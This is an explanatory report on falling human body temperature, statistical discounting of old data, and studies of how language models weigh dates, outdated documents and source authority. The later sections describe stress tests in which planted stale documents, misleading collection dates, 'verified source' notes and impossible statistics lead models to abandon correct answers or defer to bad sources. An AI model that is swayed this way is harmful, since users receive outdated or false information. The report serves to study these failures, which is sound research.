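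Chance cannot explain the difference. Healthy people's armpit temperatures have a standard deviation of about 0.5 °C, so an average over 25,000 people would have a random error of about 0.003 °C. Either Wunderlich's measurements were biased, his patients were unrepresentative, or people have cooled. In the formula, σ for an old figure like this must include the systematic errors, because the random error is negligible.

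Protsiv, Ley and colleagues (2020), in *Decreasing human body temperature in the United States since the Industrial Revolution*, argue for real cooling. They analyzed 677,423 readings from three groups of Americans:

- Union Army veterans of the Civil War, whom doctors examined between 1862 and 1930 for their pensions
- participants in a national health survey from 1971 to 1975
- outpatients at Stanford from 2007 to 2017.

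After adjusting for age, height and weight, the researchers found that body temperature fell by 0.03 °C for each later decade of birth. Men born in the early 19th century were 0.59 °C warmer than men today. The researchers think the most likely cause is less chronic inflammation, since infections such as tuberculosis and gum disease have become rarer. Heated and air-conditioned homes may also have contributed.

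Critics doubt the early readings. Philip Mackowiak, a professor of medicine who has studied Wunderlich's work, told Scientific American's *Are Human Body Temperatures Cooling Down?* that data from the Civil War era are inherently suspect, because nobody can check the veterans' health, the thermometers or where doctors placed them. The pediatrician Clay Jones, writing for Science-Based Medicine, adds that the records also lack the time of day, and temperature can vary by 0.5 °C between morning and late afternoon. Protsiv's team calculated that even if every veteran had been examined late in the afternoon, this would explain less than 0.05 °C of the fall.

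Where the thermometer was placed matters more. *Normal Body Temperature* (Geneva, Cuzzo and colleagues, 2019), a review of 36 studies, gives the midpoint of the normal range as about 36.6 °C in the mouth and 36.0 °C in the armpit. That gap is as large as the whole disputed fall. But it weakens the critics' case, because any armpit readings would have made the veterans look cooler than they were. Jones replies that the gap measured today may not hold for the crude thermometers of the time.

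Protsiv's team has two main arguments against a fault in the instruments. One is that body temperature also fell by 0.02 °C per birth decade among the veterans alone, and a doctor's thermometer doesn't depend on when the patient was born. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because thermometers could have changed between the readings being compared. A man born in 1820 turned 60 in 1880, and a man born in 1840 turned 60 in 1900, so comparing them at that age means comparing readings taken 20 years apart.

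The other argument is that temperatures kept falling between the 1970s survey and the Stanford records, when thermometers should have been reliable. That is better evidence, although the survey used mercury thermometers and Stanford used digital ones. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Protsiv and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows how, or whether, anyone calibrated the thermometers for the two older groups. They also could not rule out that some doctors wrote down the temperature they expected.

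Evidence against Wunderlich's instruments is no more decisive. A museum in Philadelphia owns a thermometer he is thought to have used. According to the Los Angeles Times' *It turns out temp itself has a little fever*, Mackowiak found it read 1.5 °C too high. Subtracting 1.5 from 37 gives 35.5 °C, which is below the modern armpit average. If every reading had been that far off, people would have warmed since 1851. But the thermometer may have changed with age, or Wunderlich may have used others.

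A study from Bolivia makes rapid drift more believable. Gurven, Kraft and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly declining body temperature in a tropical human population*, examined 17,958 readings from 5,481 Tsimane adults, who live by farming and foraging. Their average temperature fell from about 37.0 °C in the early 2000s to 36.5 °C by 2018, nearly twenty times as fast as in the United States. Infections and other diagnosed illnesses didn't account for the decline, which also appeared among people doctors had found healthy.

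The project switched from mouth to ear thermometers in 2006, so the instruments could also have affected this result. The team adjusted for the switch, and in Geneva's review ear readings are slightly higher than mouth readings, so the switch itself is unlikely to explain the decline. A faulty batch of ear thermometers could still have had some effect, but it would have to account for a decline that continued for years.

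A real fall in body temperature and error may both contribute to the gap between Wunderlich's average and modern ones. About 16 decades separate his first measurements from the Stanford records, and at 0.03 °C per decade the trend would lower his 37.0 °C to 36.5 °C. Wunderlich measured armpits, so this result should be compared with the modern armpit average of 36.0 °C rather than the mouth average of 36.6 °C, which it nearly matches. The trend therefore explains only about half of the gap. The rest would have to come from his thermometers, his patients (many of whom were ill), or differences between modern studies.

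An assistant asked for the normal temperature today can answer "about 36.6 °C in the mouth" whether Wunderlich was wrong or people have cooled, because there are plenty of good modern measurements. The cause of the difference matters for historical questions and for how long the new figure will last. At the American rate, that figure would take over 30 years to fall by another 0.1 °C, and Gurven's team notes that the American trend has recently flattened or even reversed.

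### How statisticians discount old data

Clinical trials raise a similar problem. A trial normally compares patients on a new treatment with a control group on the usual one. If an earlier trial followed patients on the usual treatment, researchers can reuse their data as *historical controls* and recruit fewer new control patients. But care improves over time, so the earlier patients may have done worse for reasons unrelated to the new treatment.

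In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed conditions for combining old controls with new ones. According to *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, there are six, and reviewers at the US drug regulator sometimes cite them. They include having the same investigators run both studies, with similar patients, in roughly the same period.

Old data seldom meet these conditions exactly. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with questions about three areas, which work for single figures too:

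- **Measurement.** Did both studies define and measure the outcome in the same way? Tests become more sensitive, and a term such as "partial response" can keep its name while its definition changes.
- **People.** Were the patients alike, and did they enter the study by the same route? If only one study made patients stop their previous drugs and wait before starting, anyone who died during the wait is missing from its results.
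- **Disease and treatment.** Has anything changed in the illness or the care? Better screening finds cases earlier, microbes become resistant, and doctors have steadily improved stem cell transplants.

Hatswell's team applied the questions to cetuximab, a drug for bowel cancer. All 329 patients in the main trial received the drug, alone or with another drug, so the trial could not show how cetuximab compared with ordinary care. Other researchers later searched patient records at the trial's three largest centers and found 66 people who had received ordinary care. The choice of centers was sensible, but the published report didn't describe the patients' characteristics and covered only how long they lived. The report therefore didn't allow a comparison of how often tumors shrank, the trial's main outcome.

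Once researchers have decided that the old data are comparable enough to use, they need to decide how much to discount them. The best-known method is the *power prior*, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior for θ ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity. The likelihood L measures how well each possible value of θ predicts the old data, and π₀ represents what researchers believed before they had any data. The old data have no effect when a₀ is 0 and count in full when it is 1.

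For outcomes that either happen or don't, *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) counts each old patient as a fraction a₀ of a new one. Suppose 30 of 100 old patients recovered and 25 of 50 new ones did. With a₀ = 0.25, the old group counts as 25 patients with 7.5 recoveries, so the combined recovery rate is 32.5/75, or 43%. Full pooling would give 37%, and ignoring the old patients would give 50%.

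For a measurement with a bell-shaped error, the power divides the weight in the same way, turning a variance of σ² into σ²/a₀. Drift can therefore be expressed as a power:

a₀ = σ² / (σ² + qt)

In the example this is 4/94, so 40 years of drift leave the old study with about 4% of its original weight.

*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* notes that experts find it hard to choose a value for a₀ and that the choice affects how the whole trial performs. Later methods set a₀ from the data, giving the old results more weight the better they agree with the new ones. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives one such value, which equals 1 when the old and new data are fully compatible. Hatswell's team warns that none of the usual methods guarantees that the false positive rate will stay at the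 intended 5%.

All of this assumes that the new data are sound. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* justifies the upper limit of 1 by arguing that it generally makes no sense to weight old data more heavily than current data. That is reasonable when the current data come from a randomized trial, but not when they come from an unsourced web page. Most of the discount should then apply to the new figure. The page's bias reduces its weight to 1/101, or about 1%, of what its stated error alone would justify.

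An assistant that used the trial methods unchanged could make a serious mistake. If it weights the old source by how well it agrees with the new one, it will discount a good study when a bad page contradicts it.

### Where the drift and bias estimates come from

The best source for q is repeated measurements of the same quantity by the same method. Suppose surveys ten years apart, each with an error of ± 1, show changes of +7, −4 and +3. The squared changes average 24.7. Measurement error accounts for 2 of this, because each change involves two surveys with a variance of 1 each. Dividing the remaining 22.7 by ten years gives a q of about 2.3. With only three changes, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

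For a physical constant, q is zero no matter how old the measurement is. The reader may still need to increase σ, because laboratories often understate their errors.

The bias b can be estimated from the errors of similar sources on questions whose answers are now known. If five past claims were off by 4, −12, 9, −6 and 15, the squared errors average about 100. Subtracting the stated variance of 1 leaves about 99, and b is the square root of that, about 10.

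*Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* applies this kind of check to childhood cancer. It compares the results researchers expected in control groups with the actual results, and finds evidence that studies with historical controls are biased in favor of the new treatment. A bias that is usually in the same direction can be partly corrected, as with the sellers' pages.

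Often there is no such record, and the reader has to guess. In that case it helps to try several values, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* recommends for the power prior. The table does this for the example, with the old figure still 40 years old:

| Likely bias of the new source | No drift | Typical change of 1.5 a year (q = 2.25) | Typical change of 3 a year (q = 9) |
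|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108.0 | 109.9 | 110.0 |
| 5 | 101.3 | 107.8 | 109.3 |
| 10 | 100.4 | 104.8 | 107.8 |
| 20 | 100.1 | 101.9 | 104.8 |

If the quantity doesn't drift, the exact bias b is unimportant, because any value from 5 upward leaves the estimate within 1.3 of the old figure. It is enough to know that the page is poor. With drift, halving or doubling b moves the estimate by about 3. Wrongly assuming no drift distorts the uncertainty more than the estimate. It turns 104.8 ± 7.0 into 100.4 ± 2.0, so the true value could be well outside the stated range.

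Two cells of the table contain the same estimate, 104.8, but the uncertainty is 7.0 in one and 13.8 in the other. This is because the weights depend only on the ratio of the two variances, while the uncertainty depends on their size. Overestimating drift and bias together can therefore leave the estimate unchanged but make it look much less certain than it is.

A reader who can't make even a rough guess at the bias, b, can instead calculate how small it would have to be for the page to get more than half the weight. Without drift, that happens only if 1 + b² is less than 4, which means a bias below about 1.7. Few people would believe the bias is that small for a page with no method behind its number, and they can reject the idea without settling on a value for b.

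## How language models respond to dates and outdated documents

A language model seldom does a calculation like the one above before it answers. It responds to the text in its input, including any dates, in ways it learned during training. Researchers have measured some of these responses by changing only a date or a document.

### False dates on search results

In many search systems, a fast program finds perhaps a hundred passages and a language model then sorts them by relevance, a step called re-ranking. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether dates alone would change the order. For each of 129 questions, a model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then gave each passage an invented publication date, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the lowest-ranked, in one-year steps, and had the model rank them again.

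All seven models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and all ranked passages higher when they looked newer. This made the top ten passages 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average. Larger models generally shifted less, and GPT-4o's top ten became about 1.3 years newer.

These shifts are modest, since sorting by date alone would have made the top ten 90 years newer. Some of the effect may also be noise. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer on average.

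A second test, with four of the models, provides stronger evidence. Each model chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. Up to 25% of the choices reversed, depending on the model. Adding any text to a passage might change a close choice, but probably not that often.

### Evidence from newer systems

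These numbers describe earlier models and don't establish how current ones behave. The newer evidence is less direct and mixed.

AI search services cite recent pages. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compares several of them with Google on questions about cars. The median age of the pages they cited ranged from 148 to 217 days, against 493 days for Google. The difference could come from the search software, the language model or both. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) finds that a page's age affects whether a service retrieves and cites it, but hardly affects where it appears in the answer. Some of this preference for recent pages is sensible. For questions about current events and other fast-changing matters, 61% of the pages with a date were less than a month old, compared with 32% for all questions.

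Models also mention a paper's newness as a reason for recommending it. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) examines how eight models justified their recommendations. Of the phrases that appealed to something other than a paper's content, 14% were about how recent the paper was and 38% were about citations.

In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), however, most of the models tested cited older papers than human authors did. The gap was usually widest, at roughly 1.5 to 3 years, when the citation drew a contrast with earlier work. That would make sense if the models relied on memory.

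### Three dates that a model can confuse

A document in a model's input can come with several dates, and software does not always make clear what each one means. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, distinguish three:

- The *question date* is the time the question is about.
- The *revision date* is when someone last changed the text.
- The *collection date* is when software fetched a copy.

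The date a page was collected is almost no evidence of whether the page is right, because fetching an old page does not update its contents. Some commercial web-crawling tools supply this date with each page, though nobody knows how often it reaches a model.

The team gave models an older and a newer revision of the same Wikipedia page and changed only the collection dates. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025:

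| | Older revision | Newer revision |
|---|---|---|
| Team in the text | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | August 30, 2024 | July 8, 2025 |
| Collection date, first version | July 17, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Collection date, second version | July 16, 2025 | July 17, 2025 |

The correct answer is Boston in both versions. Yet across 595 pages, five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate in the second version, where the older revision's collection date matched the question date. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%, and Phi-4 from 51% to 4%. In most cases where a model no longer answered correctly, it gave the outdated answer instead.

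Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped, and the losses were still 38 to 51 points on a separate set of 128 pages. Losses rose to 92 to 96 points for invented people and companies, which could not have been in any model's training data. The effect nearly disappeared when both collection dates were months after the question date. The models seem to have matched the question date to a nearby date on a document, regardless of what that date meant.

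Letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering reduced its loss from 30 points to 11, but Nemotron-3-Nano, another reasoning model, still lost 52.

The two strongest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were hardly affected. They lost 0.4 to 2.3 points on the 128 Wikipedia pages, which could be chance. Without the documents, they got only 22% and 8% right at their higher effort setting, so they weren't simply answering from memory. On the invented records, both answered everything correctly at high effort. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points, mainly because it added extra text or mentioned both answers. Only one of its 256 answers gave just the outdated fact.

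Large effects in small open models therefore may not hold for the leading ones. The swap is also artificial, and Oh and colleagues don't use it to estimate how often live systems make mistakes.

The date on which someone asks a question can slightly affect the answer. Some providers insert today's date into a hidden instruction to the model. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that, with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1's accuracy on a set of hard science questions varied by up to 4% within one week in December 2025.

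### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

The models in Oh's study could choose a newer text, whereas *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) examines what happens when the only document a model receives is outdated. The researchers collected 317 reversals of accepted knowledge: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

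The researchers first asked each question without a document. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly, then added an outdated document and asked again. This separates mistakes caused by the document from those the model would have made anyway.

The document was very short, just a year and the old recommendation. For medical questions, the researchers varied its label and whether the prompt told the model to follow the document over its own knowledge. The table gives the share of correct answers that the document overturned:

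| Label on the document | Told to follow it? | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | No | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral | Yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76% | 66% |

The result in the first row is the most worrying, because nothing in the prompt instructed the models to rely on the document. The results in the last two rows are harder to call errors, because the models were following the prompt.

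One outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%) from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. The same caution applies to this figure, which most likely comes from a prompt with the instruction to follow the document and so should not be compared with the 30% and 37%. Ahmed and colleagues do not explicitly name the prompt for this test, but they report the result alongside others from prompts with that instruction, and their appendix gives it as the standard wording for the main tests. In the other three subjects, where GPT-5.5 answered far fewer questions, an outdated document overturned between 11% and 26% of its correct answers.

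When the researchers gave six open-weight models the current recommendation instead, with the same instruction, each model answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. So the models could use a document they were given, but they also followed outdated ones.

Recognizing that a document was doubtful did not reliably stop a model from using it. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked two small models whether each recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations uncertain. But when told to follow the document, it answered incorrectly on 36 of the 49 questions where it had given that label and had known the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B labeled every outdated recommendation superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 current ones.

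### Saying when the evidence stopped applying

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates could help. For 50 of the reversals, they could determine when the old recommendation stopped applying. They showed four models each old document twice, once with an evaluation date when it was still valid and once with a later date when it was not. A model that judged perfectly would always give the old answer in the first case and never in the second, a gap of 100 percentage points.

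| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only dates, even the large models gave nearly the same answers in both cases. Once it also stated when the evidence had stopped applying, they switched answers almost perfectly.

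The poor results in the first column are partly to be expected. A model can't tell from a 2015 document and a 2024 question whether anyone withdrew the advice in between. It has to remember the reversal or look it up. The statement in the prompt supplied this missing fact.

Tests inside the two large models fit this explanation. The researchers copied the internal activity for the evaluation date from a prompt where the advice was valid into one where it was not. This pushed the models strongly back toward the old answer, while doing the same for the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also help the models compare ordinary dates and numbers. The models may be comparing the evaluation date with a stated limit, much as they compare any two numbers, and they couldn't do that without being given the limit.

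For an old scientific figure, the equivalent of that limit is its current standing, which a system could record in a note such as "retracted in 2023" or "still the recommended value in the 2025 evaluation". The experiment suggests that large models would use such a note well, although it tested recommendations and rules rather than scientific figures. Someone would still have to check that the note was true.

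### Re-ranking by date

One remedy is to stop outdated documents from reaching the model. Ordinary similarity search does this badly, because two versions of a fact usually have nearly the same wording. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a re-ranker that takes dates into account. It gives each document a score:

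score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says that it replaces earlier advice

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. For each question, the collection held one up-to-date document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the share of overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but the rates were still between 53% and 61%. It helped very little without dates, and it never selected the up-to-date document when the dates were wrong.

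This remedy could do harm when the older document is the better one. Suppose a collection contains the 1985 seasickness trial and the manufacturer's product page from 2026, and these are its oldest and newest documents. If the trial has a similarity of 0.8 and the page only 0.5, their scores are

trial: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40

product page: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

The product page ranks well above the trial. The trial's similarity score would have to exceed the page's by a full point to overcome the recency bonus, which is practically impossible. The rule worked in the experiment because the newer document was always correct.

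### Outdated knowledge in training memory

An assistant may also start with an outdated answer of its own. Two studies tested this in medicine by asking models questions without giving them any documents.

In the first study, by Vladika and colleagues, the models chose among three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Random guessing would produce the outdated verdict a third of the time, so the models' rate of 32% to 41% on changed questions doesn't show that they remembered the old reviews.

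The study's better evidence comes from the full set of questions, where the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year, even though the models' training text ran to 2023. This suggests the models had learned older findings better than newer ones they had probably also seen.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test that distinguishes outdated knowledge from ignorance more clearly. They compared successive editions of treatment guidelines and turned 721 differences into multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know".

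GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the outdated advice 15% of the time, and one of the two wrong answers 3% of the time. If it had been guessing when it didn't know the current advice, it would have picked the wrong answers far more often. Most of the smaller models chose the current advice between 45% and 60% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, without a sudden drop at a model's training cutoff.

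The models' accuracy on a guideline's past advice was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on its current advice. In a related test, the researchers asked whether, in each year from 2000 to 2026, the old and new statements agreed with the latest guideline at that time. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right point in about 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. The test is demanding, but it suggests that models don't reliably remember when advice changed, which they would need to know to judge an old document from its date.

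Search tools did not solve the problem. One set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy from 80% to 85% on current advice and from 38% to 52% on past advice. Another lowered its accuracy on current advice to 77%. In one failure the researchers examined, the search returned the right guideline along with other web pages, and the model still answered incorrectly.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) found a similar problem with facts that had changed after the models' training. The models often answered from the short excerpts in the search results without opening the pages, and these answers were more often outdated. A model has a much easier task when it is given one clear, current document, as in the work by Ahmed's team, than when it has to search.

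Adding a date to the question can help only when the model has already learned the newer fact. When the four small models in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* named a former office-holder despite having learned the current one, adding a phrase such as "as of 2024" made them give the current name in 61% to 81% of cases.

### Why models can favor new dates and still follow old documents

Fang's models had to rank several passages, and they ranked a passage slightly higher when it had a newer date. Ahmed's models were given a question and one outdated document. They had no newer document to choose, and they tended to repeat what the outdated one said. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different.

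A model can rank a page higher because it is dated 2025, then accept advice from 2012 if that is all the search returns. It does not check in either case whether the evidence still applies. In Oh's experiment, a date unrelated to the content changed the answer.

The two tendencies can also combine within one system. For example, a re-ranker might put a recent page with no evidence at the top of the results, and the model that writes the answer might follow it. If the older, better source never reaches the second model, that model can't weigh it against the recent page.

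### A valid old figure against a newer weak source

None of these experiments tests the hard case, in which the older source is right and the newer one gives little evidence. Fang's passages were equally relevant, and nobody scored whether they were true. In Oh's experiment and Ahmed's re-ranking test, the newer text was always the right one, so a model that simply chose the newest text would have done extremely well in both.

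In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing how models weigh a source's date against its reliability. They gave seven small open-weight models a written summary and a series of numbers that led to opposite predictions about a risk. In one test the two sources covered different periods, and the newer was always right. In another they covered the same period, but one had half its numbers missing or a note saying that its data were incomplete or corrupted. The models followed the newer source in the first test more consistently than they followed the more reliable source in the second. This suggests that a recent date might outweigh a warning about quality, but the researchers never tested a case where the newer source was the less reliable one.

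*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how models weigh the quality of evidence, without varying dates. Eight models read conflicting abstracts in cases where expert reviewers thought one conclusion clearly had better support, for example from a randomized trial. The models' main conclusions matched the reviewers' in only 4% to 34% of these cases, and in most of the failures the model did not commit to an answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models also tend to trust institutions over individuals, which could lead them to keep an official old figure or to prefer a newer page that merely looks official.

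The first two rows of Ahmed's table may be the best available hint about the hard case. The document contained no evidence, only a year and a recommendation, yet it overturned about a third of the correct answers. Calling it "most current" raised that share sharply in one of the two models. An unsupported number on a page from this year could plausibly do the same to a correct old figure, at least in small models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 ignored misleading collection dates, which is a different task from resisting a recent page with a wrong number.

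## How language models respond to a source's standing and apparent rigour

A respected publisher's name or a detailed account of methods can also sway a model, as it can a person. In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that models paid little attention to such signs and much more to relevance. They gave models pairs of web passages with opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, then edited passages to see what made a model side with them more often. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone had no effect or made a passage less convincing, but adding an opening sentence that said the passage was about the question helped a great deal.

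The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. Wan and colleagues also did not give the models each page's address or date, so the publisher's standing could hardly affect the answer. Later studies supplied a source's name or description and found that it affected the models' answers.

### The publisher's name

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 conflicts about invented people, buildings and companies, which no model could know from training. Each conflict consisted of two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The model had to choose answer A or answer B. A model may lean toward one answer anyway, so the researchers measured how far naming the sources moved it:

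source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without them

Suppose a model has a 50% probability of choosing table A over table B when neither has a source. If that rises to 62% when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the government source is 12 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first table.

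All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Eleven ranked governments and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Nothing in the tables could settle the question, but most models usually picked an answer even when they could reply that there was none.

Real names have similar effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of papers or news stories with the same content but different publishers. Models sensibly chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and only 19% for computer vision papers. But many weighed a publisher's age differently depending on whether it was given as a founding year or as the equivalent number of years. Telling models to disregard the source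 mostly failed.

Preferring good publishers is useful until the preference outweighs the content. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly work. They compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. In cases where a model picked only one of the two, it picked the worse result 68% of the time when that result came from a website it favored and the better one came from a website it avoided. When the websites were reversed, it picked the worse result 2% of the time.

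Putting a favored website's name on the same item made every model select it more often. Adding details missing from the search results weakened this preference. Models may use the name to guess what a short excerpt leaves out, which is not always a mistake. These requirements concern how well a result fits a request, so the 68% does not measure how often models choose a false claim over a true one.

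### When a weaker source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues also set a government source against social media users in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media answer. In the third, the models kept the government's answer. The models responded far more to a second copy of one person's claim than to a second person who agreed, although only the second person's agreement adds any evidence.

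Repetition could work for or against an old figure. If ten shops repeat a manufacturer's new number, a model may treat it as well supported. The many sources that repeat the old figure of 60 milligrams for a lethal dose of nicotine could have the same effect.

Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. The researchers therefore trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer as if the repetition were not there. They used two copies of it. The first, called the teacher, stayed fixed and saw each conflict without repetition. The second, the student, saw each conflict both with and without repetition, and training reduced this quantity:

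loss = 0.2 × (gap between student and teacher when nothing repeats) + 0.8 × (gap between the student's answer with repetition and the teacher's without)

Each gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the student from losing its original preferences, and the second trains it to ignore repetition.

Training used newspapers and named individuals as sources, and testing used governments and social media users. When a government's claim conflicted with an unsourced one, the training and an added prompt to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, or by 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

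The method preserves the teacher's preferences, so it makes a model more consistent without improving them. Software could also delete exact copies before the model sees them. This is harder on the real web, because copied claims are often reworded.

### "Verified" answers and expert disagreement

Newer models can still defer to a source simply because it is labelled as reliable. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a one-sentence note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". The note overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers.

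In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. In three open-weight models, the researchers could suppress deference to sources while leaving much of the deference to users intact, and vice versa. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to stop it from deferring to a bad web page.

Changing an answer is worthwhile only if the model corrects more mistakes than it creates. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out the condition for yes-or-no questions. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers the model abandons, and b the share of wrong answers it changes. Accuracy rises only if

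b / h > a / (1 − a)

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons a tenth of those right answers, it loses nine. To make up for that, it must correct nine of its ten wrong answers. This is harder with numerical figures, because the model can replace one wrong number with another.

Tang and Lin had models answer from an excerpt, then told them that a specialist disagreed, without giving a reason. Accuracy fell in all five models in the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its correct answers when a specialist disagreed and 10.0% when an anonymous critic did. In four newer models, calling the critic a specialist mattered less, raising the share of changed answers by about 2 percentage points when both critics made the same argument. One of the four, Claude Opus 4.8, lost no accuracy when a specialist disagreed.

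In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models moved toward clearly false claims as the cited source became more authoritative, but moved further away from claims stated in absolute terms.

### Statistics that cannot be right

A source can also gain trust from how it presents its numbers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice impossible statistics. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, which was customer retention, the return on advertising, or how common a disease was. In different versions of the chat, one source, an analyst, gave only a number, added a sensible method, or added both that method and statistics that were either valid or impossible.

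They measured the analyst's pull on the model's own estimate:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A pull of 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of the others, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. In one case, the others averaged about 82% and the analyst gave 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%, a pull of 0.8 to 0.9.

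One of the impossible statistics was a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. The standard error of a percentage depends on the sample size, and here it is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million customers.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a plausible method moved the models most of the way toward the analyst's figure. Valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics, which should have added nothing, added about 74% as much as valid ones. A number alone had little influence, and so did technical jargon that did not suit the task. Asked which source they would rely on most, the models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, and 7% to 36% of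 the time when the analyst gave only a number.

When asked to review the analyst's message alone, the models identified the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. In the advertising example, the flaw was a p-value too small for an experiment with only 14 regions. The models caught it between 0% and 23% of the time, so they seem mostly unable to detect that flaw.

The reviews also criticized every valid message. A model's criticism of a statistic is therefore useful only if it identifies a specific error that someone can check.

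In the chat, five of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. This reasoning included doubts about the narrow interval in 12% to 29% of cases, and in roughly half to three-quarters of those the model still endorsed the analyst. This pattern fits measurements inside two models, where a simple classifier could usually use internal activity to tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the model read one claim, but did little better than chance when the model read all four sources.

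Pradhan and Goley then tried adding instructions. One told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. Another listed the exact checks that would expose the flaws. Each cell of the table gives the analyst's pull with impossible statistics, then with valid ones:

| Model | No added instruction | Told to check the statistics | Given the exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
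| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
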